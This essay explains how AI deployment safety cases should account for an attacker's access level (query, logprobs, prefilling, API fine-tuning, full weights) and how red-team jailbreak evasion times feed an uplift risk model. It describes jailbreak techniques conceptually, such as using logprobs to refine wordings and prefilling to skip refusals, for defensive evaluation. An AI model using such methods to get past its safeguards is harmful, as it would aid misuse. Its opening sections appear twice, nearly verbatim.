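# How safety cases for AI deployment should weigh attacks by the access they need

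## What is a deployment safety case, and what access can an attacker have?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, a firm mostly had to show that its design followed a set of rules, and critics objected that this gave the firm little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Developers of the most capable AI models have started to adopt the idea, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) finds safety cases in the leading developers' safety policies. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there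 is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

A deployment safety case supports one decision: whether to release a particular model in a particular way. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the model does not give cyberattackers dangerous help. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) ends one such chain with the claim that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software flaws. The test scores are the evidence. The argument from the scores back to the broad claim holds only if the tasks resemble real attacks, and the developer has to state and defend that assumption.

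The setting a safety case states matters as much as its claim. For AI models, Buhl and colleagues include who can access the model, and how, among the key elements of the setting. A case for a model that anyone can query with a free account does not apply once the model's weights are published. Goemans and colleagues add that a case for open release needs more foresight, because people can copy and share an open model, so the developer cannot take it back.

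Safety cases about misuse come in two main kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not help with the harm even without safeguards. An attacker's access then matters only to the extent that it lets them make the model more capable, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues leaves a buffer for further training and better prompting. In a safeguards case, the developer admits that the model could help but argues that its safeguards, such as refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans, stop it from doing so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's published approach, calls this a "red teamed" case because the main evidence comes from a red team, people the developer has asked to attack the safeguards.

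Developers now need safeguards cases for released models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's own assessments found Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities available nowhere else. This rules out an inability case for biology, so the safety case must depend on which attacks the safeguards can withstand.

### The system around the model

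The public uses a system, and the model is one part of it. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, defines a model as the trained neural network with its architecture and weights, and a system as the result of integrating that network into something larger. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's safeguards. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. An input classifier, a separate program, screens each request before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the request and the answer together. Both log what they block. The developer suspends users who keep sending suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and in the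 worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to return under a new account. The developer also pays for reports of successful attacks and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on the attacks it has learned of.

Fable 5 had part of this working in August 2026. It used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to detect biology requests that Anthropic restricts. When a classifier detected one, the system sent the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, which answered the user instead.

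A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain with little extra effort. Researchers define "universal" differently. Clymer and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if any question can be rewritten, automatically or trivially, to get the same response that unrestricted access would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires the technique to succeed on more than 75% of attempts in at least one misuse domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and estimates the dollar cost of finding one. A technique that fails on a fifth of requests is universal under the second definition but not the first, so a developer who writes "we found no universal jailbreak" has to say which definition applies.

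### Six levels of access

A harmless example can show what an attacker gets at each level of access. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, includes a quiz question asking for the Greek name for the sun, which is Helios. Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to give Greek names for heavenly bodies, and an attacker wants this one.

| Access | What the attacker can change | What comes back for the sun question |
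|---|---|---|
| A block or an answer only | The request | Whether the system blocked it |
| Full text | The request | The whole refusal or the whole answer |
| Logprobs | The request | The text, with a number for each likely word |
| Control of the answer's opening | The request and the first words of the answer | Whatever the model writes next |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | A retrained copy to query, and a few training statistics |
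| Full weights | Anything in the model | Every internal number, as well as the text |

An API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people typing in a chat window, send requests to the model.

The top two rows are both query access, also known as black-box access. An interface that reports only whether a request was blocked gives an attacker one bit of information per request, but real interfaces tend to return a little more. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block arrives with a refusal marker, the policy category and a short explanation, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Programmers need this information to handle errors, but it also lets an attacker tell which layer stopped the request. For the sun question, the attacker would learn whether to work on the classifier or the model.

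A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. To turn logits into probabilities, the system raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) states that a logprob of 0.0 means a probability of 100% and that lower probabilities have negative logprobs.

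Suppose the model's answer to the sun question can begin with only three tokens: "Sorry", which starts a refusal; "The", which starts a full sentence containing the answer; and "Helios".

| First token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 5 | 148.41 | 93.6% | −0.066 |
| The | 2 | 7.39 | 4.7% | −3.066 |
| Helios | 1 | 2.72 | 1.7% | −4.066 |

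The third column sums to 158.52, and 148.41 divided by 158.52 is 0.936. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits (3 between "Sorry" and "The" in both columns), so the logprobs reveal the logits up to an additive constant. A real model has many thousands of possible tokens, and an API may show only a few of them. The API that OpenAI described in 2023 returned logprobs for up to five tokens per position.

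Suppose the attacker rewords the question, and the logit for "The" rises from 2 to 3. Its probability goes from 4.7% to 11.7%. If the system always prints the most likely token, an attacker who sees only text gets "Sorry" both times and learns nothing. With logprobs, the same attacker sees that the new wording helped. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, so an attacker with text alone could send each wording repeatedly and count the refusals. But telling 4.7% from 11.7% with reasonable confidence takes a couple of hundred tries of each wording, and on a monitored account any of those tries could lead to a ban. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators get the same advantage, because logprobs allow a direct estimate where text alone would require repeated sampling. Logprobs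 are one form of score access, which means seeing numbers the system computes but not having its weights. Another is seeing a classifier's score for how harmful a request looks.

In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. This shows the attacker no new numbers. In Anthropic's example, the opening is "The best answer is (", and the model only has to supply a letter. In the forbidden version of the question, this skips the position where "Sorry" had a probability of 93.6%, though the model may still refuse later in the answer. Not every model allows prefilling, and Anthropic's API returns an error for those of its models that don't.

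Fine-tuning means further training on new examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer does this through an API. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, OpenAI uses them to update the weights of a copy of the model, and the customer gets back a name to use when querying that copy. OpenAI has closed this service to new users and is winding it down. Examples that answer questions about Greek names could teach the copy to answer "Helios". The attacker sees the copy's answers and figures such as the loss, a measure of training error, but never the changed weights. The copy stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still put classifiers in front of it and close the account.

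An attacker with the full weights avoids those outer defences by running the model on their own machine, where they have no account to lose and no classifier unless they install one. For the sun question, they can read all the logits and compute gradients, which show how a small change to any number in the model, or in its representation of the request, would raise or lower the score for "Sorry". They can also retrain the model as they like. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, compares query access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

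Of the six access levels, only the highest and lowest fit a simple ranking in which each level includes those below it. Anyone with the weights can compute logprobs, prefill an answer or fine-tune, and everyone else can at least send queries. In between, fine-tuning through an API lets an attacker change the model but learn very little about it, while logprobs let an attacker learn a great deal without changing the model. These are different kinds of risk, and a developer could sensibly offer either form of access without the other.

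Papers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts logprobs under grey-box access and fine-tuning under white-box. Charnock and colleagues put both under grey-box, unless the evaluator can also choose the mathematical objective of the training. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, "grey-box" means having the logs and system prompts of a deployed product. These schemes also describe auditors and investigators, who may have access that no ordinary attacker has. For example, Charnock and colleagues' black-box level includes versions of the model without safety training and the option of switching the classifiers off. So "our safeguards resist black-box attacks" could mean several things, and a safety case does better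 to list what the attacker can see and change.

### Access to find and access to use

All of this describes an attacker at a single moment, but an attack has at least two stages. Someone discovers it, and then someone, often a different person, runs it. Finding an attack can require far more access than using it. Suppose a researcher with the weights spends a month computing gradients and finds an odd wording of the sun question that makes the model answer. Anyone with a free account can then paste in that wording.

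Casper and colleagues reflect this in their summary of techniques. Attacks that compute gradients on the target model need white-box access or something close to it. Transfer-based attacks, which are developed on one model and then tried on another, need only queries to the target, regardless of the access used to develop them. Transfer doesn't remove the access requirements of other attacks. Retraining a model on one's own machine requires the weights, and a prefilling attack doesn't work against an API that rejects prefilled answers.

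A safety case that confuses the access needed to find an attack with the access needed to use it can understate or overstate the risk. A developer might understate it by setting aside an attack as "white-box" because its discoverer had the weights, even though the finished text works for any customer. I suspect this is the easier mistake to make, since research papers tend to label an attack by how its discoverers found it.

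## What is a deployment safety case, and what access can an attacker have?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, a firm mostly had to show that its design followed a set of rules, and critics objected that this gave the firm little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Developers of the most capable AI models have started to adopt the idea, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, finds safety cases in the safety policies of the leading developers. Buhl and colleagues concede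 that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

A deployment safety case supports a decision about whether to release a particular model in a particular way. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the model does not give cyberattackers dangerous help. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks about finding software flaws. The test scores are the evidence, and the argument explains why they support the broad claim. That argument holds only if the tasks resemble real attacks, an assumption the developer has to state and defend.

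The stated setting of a safety case matters as much as its claim. For AI models, Buhl and colleagues count who can access the model, and how, among the key elements of the setting. A case for a model that anyone with a free account can query does not apply once the model's weights are published. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open model, because people can copy and share it, so a case for open release may need more foresight.

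Safety cases about misuse come in two main kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not help with the harm even without safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. An attacker's access then matters only to the extent that it lets them make the model more capable, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues leaves a buffer for further training and better prompting. In a safeguards case, the developer admits that the model could help with the harm but argues that its safeguards stop it from doing so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, calls this a "red teamed" case because the main evidence comes from a red team, people the developer asks to attack the safeguards.

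Some released models already need a safeguards case. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic found in its own assessments that its model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities available nowhere else. That rules out an inability case for biology, so the safety case depends on which attacks the safeguards can withstand.

### The system around the model

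The public uses a system, and the model is one part of it. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, defines a model as the trained neural network with its architecture and weights, and a system as the result of integrating that network into something larger. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer's system. The developer uses refusal training to make the model decline harmful requests. An input classifier, which is a separate program, screens each request before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the request and the answer together. Both log what they block. The developer suspends users who keep sending suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and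 in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for them to return under a new account. The developer also pays for reports of successful attacks, and every 24 hours it updates the model and classifiers to defend against those it has learned of.

Fable 5 had part of this working in August 2026. It uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to detect biology requests that Anthropic restricts. When a classifier detects one, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, so the user can still get an answer.

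A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain with little extra effort. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic or trivial way to rewrite a question that gets the same response as unrestricted access would, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) requires only a success rate above 75% in at least one misuse domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It also estimates the dollar cost of finding such a technique. A technique that works on 80% of requests in a domain meets the second definition but arguably not the first, so a developer who reports finding no universal jailbreak has to say which definition applies.

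### Six levels of access

A harmless example can show what an attacker gets at each level of access. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, includes a quiz question that asks for the Greek name for the sun, which is Helios. Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to give Greek names for heavenly bodies, and an attacker wants this one.

| Access | What the attacker can change | What comes back for the sun question |
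|---|---|---|
| A block or an answer only | The request | Whether the system blocked it |
| Full text | The request | The whole refusal or the whole answer |
| Logprobs | The request | The text, with numbers for the likeliest tokens |
| Control of the answer's opening | The request and the first words of the answer | Whatever the model writes next |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | A retrained copy to query, and a few training statistics |
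| Full weights | Anything in the model | Every internal number, as well as the text |

An API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people typing in a chat window, send requests to the model.

An attacker who sees only blocks and one who sees full answers both have query access, also known as black-box access. A bare block carries one bit of information per request, but real interfaces can return a little more. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block arrives with a refusal marker, the policy category and a short explanation, while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Programmers need this information to handle refusals properly, but it also lets an attacker see whether the classifier or the model stopped a request such as the sun question.

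A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time. For each possible next token, it computes a raw score called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the system raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a logprob of 0.0 means a probability of 100%, and that lower probabilities have negative logprobs.

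Suppose the model's answer to the sun question can begin with only three tokens: "Sorry", which starts a refusal; "The", which starts a full sentence containing the answer; and "Helios".

| First token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 5 | 148.41 | 93.6% | −0.066 |
| The | 2 | 7.39 | 4.7% | −3.066 |
| Helios | 1 | 2.72 | 1.7% | −4.066 |

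The exponentials sum to 158.52, and 148.41 divided by 158.52 is 0.936. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits (3 between "Sorry" and "The" in both columns), so the logprobs determine the logits up to a constant. A real model has many thousands of possible tokens, and an API may show logprobs for only a few of them. The API that OpenAI described returned up to five per position.

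Now suppose the attacker rewords the question and the logit for "The" rises from 2 to 3, which raises its probability from 4.7% to 11.7%. If the system always prints the most likely token, an attacker who sees only text gets "Sorry" both times and can't tell that the new wording helped. Logprobs would show it immediately. Many systems pick tokens partly at random, so an attacker with text alone could send each wording repeatedly and count the refusals. But telling 4.7% from 11.7% with reasonable confidence takes a couple of hundred tries of each wording, and on a monitored account every try risks a ban. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same advantage for outside evaluators, who can use logprobs to estimate directly what would take repeated sampling with text alone. Score access means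 seeing numbers the system computes, such as logprobs or a classifier's score for how harmful a request looks, without having the weights.

In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. This shows the attacker no new numbers. In Anthropic's example, the opening is "The best answer is (", and the model only has to supply a letter. In the forbidden version of the question, this skips the position where "Sorry" had a probability of 93.6%, though the model may still break off and refuse later in the answer. Some models don't allow prefilling, including some of Anthropic's, for which the API returns an error.

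Fine-tuning means further training on new examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which a customer uploads a file of at least ten examples through an API. OpenAI uses them to update the weights of a copy of the model, then gives the customer a name for querying that copy. OpenAI has closed this service to new users and is winding it down. Suitable examples could teach the copy to answer "Helios". The attacker never sees the changed weights, only the copy's answers and figures such as the loss, a measure of training error. The copy stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still put classifiers in front of it and close the attacker's account.

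An attacker with the full weights can run the model on their own machine, where the outer defences, such as account bans and classifiers, no longer apply. For the sun question, they can read all the logits and compute gradients, which show how a small change to any number in the model, or in its representation of the request, would raise or lower the score for "Sorry". They can also retrain the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, compares query access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to also being able to inspect every component.

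The six levels of access are only partly ordered. Anyone with the weights can also compute logprobs, prefill an answer or fine-tune, and everyone else can at least send queries. Between those two extremes, a level doesn't always include the ones below it. Fine-tuning through an API lets an attacker change the model but reveals very little about it. An attacker can learn much more from logprobs, which don't alter the model. A developer could offer either one without the other, and removing one would leave the other available.

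The usual colour labels don't show this clearly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes token probabilities as grey-box access and fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues class both as grey-box, unless the evaluator can also choose the mathematical objective used in training. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, "grey-box" means having the logs and system prompts of a deployed product. These schemes describe auditors and investigators, who may have access that no ordinary attacker has. The black-box level in Charnock and colleagues even includes versions of the model without safety training and the option of switching off the classifiers. The claim "our safeguards resist black-box attacks" is therefore ambiguous, and it is better for a safety case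 to list what the attacker can see and change.

### Access to find and access to use

An attack has at least two stages, discovery and use, and different people often carry them out. Discovery can require far more access than use. Suppose a researcher with access to the model's weights spends a month computing gradients and finds an odd wording of the sun question that makes the model answer. Anyone with a free account can then paste in that wording.

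The summary of techniques in Casper and colleagues is consistent with this. Attacks that compute gradients on the target model need white-box access or something close to it. Transfer-based attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and then tries on another, need only queries to the target, whatever access the attacker used to develop them. Other attacks still need specific kinds of access. Retraining a model on one's own machine requires the weights, and a prefilling attack requires an API that accepts prefilled answers.

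A safety case that confuses the access used to find an attack with the access needed to carry it out can understate or overstate the risk. A developer might understate it by setting aside an attack as "white-box" because its discoverer had the weights, even though the finished text works for any customer. This is probably the easier mistake to make, since the label usually describes how the discoverers worked. Counting a prefilling attack in full against a system that does not offer prefilling would overstate the risk.

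How much the gap matters depends on whether attacks reach people other than those who find them. Clymer and colleagues assume that they do. Their red team draws on black markets and social media, as users would, and their developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice attacker might conceivably pay. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice cares about a jailbreak's price and whether it still works, and hardly at all about the skill and access needed to find it. Publishing a jailbreak gives more people access to it but also lets the developer patch against it, so a private jailbreak may last longer, though fewer people have it.

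The same problem arises with a developer's own red team. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. If a team with these advantages finds a jailbreak that needs only query access, the developer knows that the jailbreak works and that any customer could use it once told how. But the developer does not yet know how long an outsider without those advantages would take to find it. That time is a main input to the uplift model, which converts the effort of evading safeguards into an estimate of added harm.

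## How does a safety case turn an attack into an estimate of risk?

To turn an attack into an estimate of risk, a developer needs a way to measure how long it takes to evade safeguards and a rule for converting that time into expected harm. Clymer and colleagues set out both in their example safety case of May 2025. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents the example as one of several pathways.

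The top claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected large-scale harm above a set threshold. The developer chooses the unit, for instance deaths per year or money lost. This claim rests on three others:

- The assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one known pathway to harm.
- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that pathway below the threshold.
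- The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the deployment lasts.

Experts judge the claim about the pathway using tests of the model's capabilities. The claim that the risk stays below the threshold needs a measurement, and most of the paper is about how to get one.

### Measuring evasion cost

Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that match what a novice would need at each stage of the pathway. They hide the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so the team can't tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards), so a jailbreak that makes the model less capable earns only partial credit. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards.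 Clymer and colleagues call this plot a safeguard evasion cost curve.

The shape of the curve depends on the attack. If a red-teamer finds a trick that works for only one request, the curve rises by one step and the red-teamer has to start again. If they find a universal jailbreak after three weeks, the curve stays flat for those three weeks and then climbs steeply. The developer combines the curves into a probability distribution of how long a given number of requests would take, and extrapolates it beyond the length of the test.

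Account bans would disrupt this test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. So in the main evaluation, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to their time for each ban. A separate red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try. Suppose this team finds that a new account takes five days to get. A red-teamer who got 60 answers in three days, but would have lost two accounts, then has an evasion cost of 13 days, which is three days of work plus ten days of penalties.

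Patching distorts the test in a different way. The developer patches every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. A novice with a universal jailbreak would therefore get about three useful answers before the patch, while a red-teamer could use it on the whole list of requests in one sitting. To correct for this, the developer patches the jailbreak during the test after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

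Faster patching forces an attacker to find more jailbreaks. Someone who needs 60 answers has to find 20 jailbreaks if each yields three answers before it is fixed 24 hours later, but only one if a fix takes three weeks. A 24-hour cycle looks optimistic, because Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that fixing the jailbreaks found by its bug bounty and outside testers had taken longer than hoped.

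### The uplift model

The uplift model treats evasion as a drain on an attacker's patience. People give up on a misuse attempt after some amount of time, and safeguards use up part of that time. The expected harm per year with no assistant deployed is

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

and the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant is

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The uplift is the difference, R(post) − R(none).

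| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| t | Time invested in an attempt |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time that people are willing to invest |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, with no assistant |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
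| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant |
| r | Number of requests answered so far |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time when there are no safeguards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered |

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt, weighting each length of time by f(t).

The paper's formula for R(none) uses p_pre, almost certainly by mistake. The paper defines p_none for this case but never uses it in a formula. With p_pre in the formula for R(none), the uplift could never be positive, because a safeguarded assistant cannot help an attacker more than the same assistant without safeguards.

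The red team's results enter through one further equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Completing r requests takes time r/Q without safeguards and E(r) longer with them. An attacker who has r answers is equally likely to succeed either way, so the safeguards shift the success curve to the right without changing its height. E(r) is random because some attackers are luckier or more skilled than others. The equation therefore holds for each possible value of E(r), and the developer averages over those values at the end.

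### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Novices make 10 attempts per year. The time they are willing to invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/60). An attempt needs 60 answered requests, which takes a novice 20 days at three requests a day. Once the novice has all 60 answers, the attempt has a 10% chance of success. Without them, it has no chance.

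| Situation | Days needed | Share of attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 71.7% | 0.72 |
| Evasion costs 1 day | 21 | 70.5% | 0.70 |
| Evasion costs 40 days | 60 | 36.8% | 0.37 |

The last column is 10 attempts times 10% times the share that last long enough. Multiplying it by D gives the expected harm, and since nobody in the example succeeds without the assistant, all of that harm is uplift. (Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The ten attempts here include people who give up sooner.)

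Safeguards that delay an attacker by one day achieve almost nothing, because very few people give up on that particular day. Halving the risk requires safeguards that take about 42 days to evade, and cutting it by 90% requires about 138 days. The time needed to evade safeguards is therefore informative only when compared with attackers' patience, which is much harder to measure. The 40-day safeguards would prevent 74% of the successes if attackers persisted for 30 days on average, but only 28% if they persisted for 120.

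A developer also has to estimate the risk from each red teamer's time before averaging, because averaging the times first can understate the risk. Suppose half the red team needs one day to evade the safeguards and the other half needs 79. The mean is still 40 days, but the expected number of successes is 0.45 per year, compared with 0.37 if everyone needed 40 days. The quick half accounts for most of the risk. The same problem arises when attackers can choose among several routes of attack that take different amounts of effort.

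The shifted curve can also mislead when attackers have an alternative to the assistant. Suppose novices could reach the same 10% chance in 50 days using books and search engines. That gives 0.43 successes per year with no assistant, so the formula gives an uplift of about −0.07 for the 40-day safeguards, as if releasing the model prevented attacks. A sensible novice would ignore the assistant, and the uplift would be roughly zero. Clymer and colleagues nearly make this point when they note that experts may not need the model at all if jailbreaking clearly takes longer than the answers would save. A developer using the formula should not let p_post fall below p_none.

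### Where the attacker's access enters

None of these formulas has a term for access, but access affects E(r), which depends on who the attacker is and what the system lets them see and change. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, whose five steps the example follows, recommends that developers state which threat actors they are considering and what they assume about them. Clymer and colleagues choose the novice with less than $30,000.

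Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than 1% of the budget a novice may have. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those two they give only a lower bound on the cost. The two prices assume the testers' own toolkit, which a novice would have to obtain or rebuild, and the tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. The estimates are also in dollars, while the uplift model uses days, so a developer has to decide how many days of effort a novice can save by paying someone. If paying saves nearly all of them, the row for one day of evasion applies, however long the discoverer worked.

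The red team stands in for this attacker, so Clymer and colleagues require it to have at least the same resources and information. Red-teamers may send any input, use other AI models and hire crowd workers. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team needs that description during the test. By the same reasoning, if the API will return logprobs or accept prefilled answers, the red team needs those features too. A curve measured only through a chat window could overstate how hard the safeguards are for API customers to evade.

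Red-teamers also need to be motivated, because a bored red team makes safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evasion, pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and avoids people who own shares in the company. Red-teamers can also answer the easiest requests first, an advantage that real attackers lack.

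Such a team should outperform most novices but may not match a well-funded group. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it may one day have to stop actors more sophisticated than its current testing can simulate. The example case addresses such actors only by claiming that the assistant would dangerously help only novices. If that claim is false, the evasion-cost curves don't cover all the attackers the assistant could dangerously help.

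The safeguards in the test also have to match the ones that each group of users faces in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and outside vendors were responsible for vetting them. These people needed no effort to evade the classifiers, so even a perfect test of the public product would have given the wrong E(r) for them.

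### When a universal jailbreak appears

Testing before release is not enough to establish the risk, because many more people will attack the system afterwards. The developer in the example therefore keeps its red team working throughout the deployment. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month limit is arbitrary.

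The paper checks this with a simulation in which novices begin attempts at random times and, at a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. Over many runs, the risk climbs after the jailbreak and then levels off. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for a one-month response.

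The delay comes from the length of the attempts, and different settings would change it. For example, the risk would have crossed the threshold sooner if it had started just below it. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix also appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the published simulation used the same code, it overstated the risk after the jailbreak, and a corrected version would show a longer delay.

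In the invented example above, a developer that took a month to respond would be too slow to stop some attackers. A novice who learned of a universal jailbreak on the day it appeared would have all 60 answers about three weeks later, and would keep them after the developer closed the system.

The plan also assumes that the developer can withdraw access, which is impossible once the weights are public. For a hosted model, withdrawal can be very fast. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export-control order on 12 June forced the company to disable the model for all customers, after the government learned of a technique for bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags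 more harmless coding requests. The suspension and repair took 19 days.

This is good evidence that a developer can carry out the plan, but weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted, because the government forced the suspension. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. It might well have patched the bypass without taking the model offline. In the safety case, the developer itself has to decide to suspend the model, based on an uncertain estimate and at its own expense.

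### How well the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so any error overstates the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, while the number of attempts stays fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in which AI also changes the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much harm they do. These effects can be as large as the effect of the safeguards. In the worked example, if the assistant's release doubled the number of attempts, the 40-day safeguards would leave 0.74 expected successes per year, slightly more than would be expected from 10 attempts with no safeguards.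 A developer can allow for this by choosing a high value for a, but can't tell from the red team's results how high it should be.

Another assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more. Figures from Anthropic's risk report show how much this matters. The company expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and it repeated an earlier estimate that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It knew of none that had become public since May 2025. In the worked example, a jailbreak that works one day in ten stretches the 20 days of requests to 200, and expected successes fall to 0.04 per year. If the novice instead saves up the questions and asks all 60 on the first day the jailbreak works, the wait is at most nine days, working through the answers still takes 20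 days, and expected successes are at least 0.62. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. It expects sustained help to matter far more, and says it is less confident in its safeguards if that is wrong.

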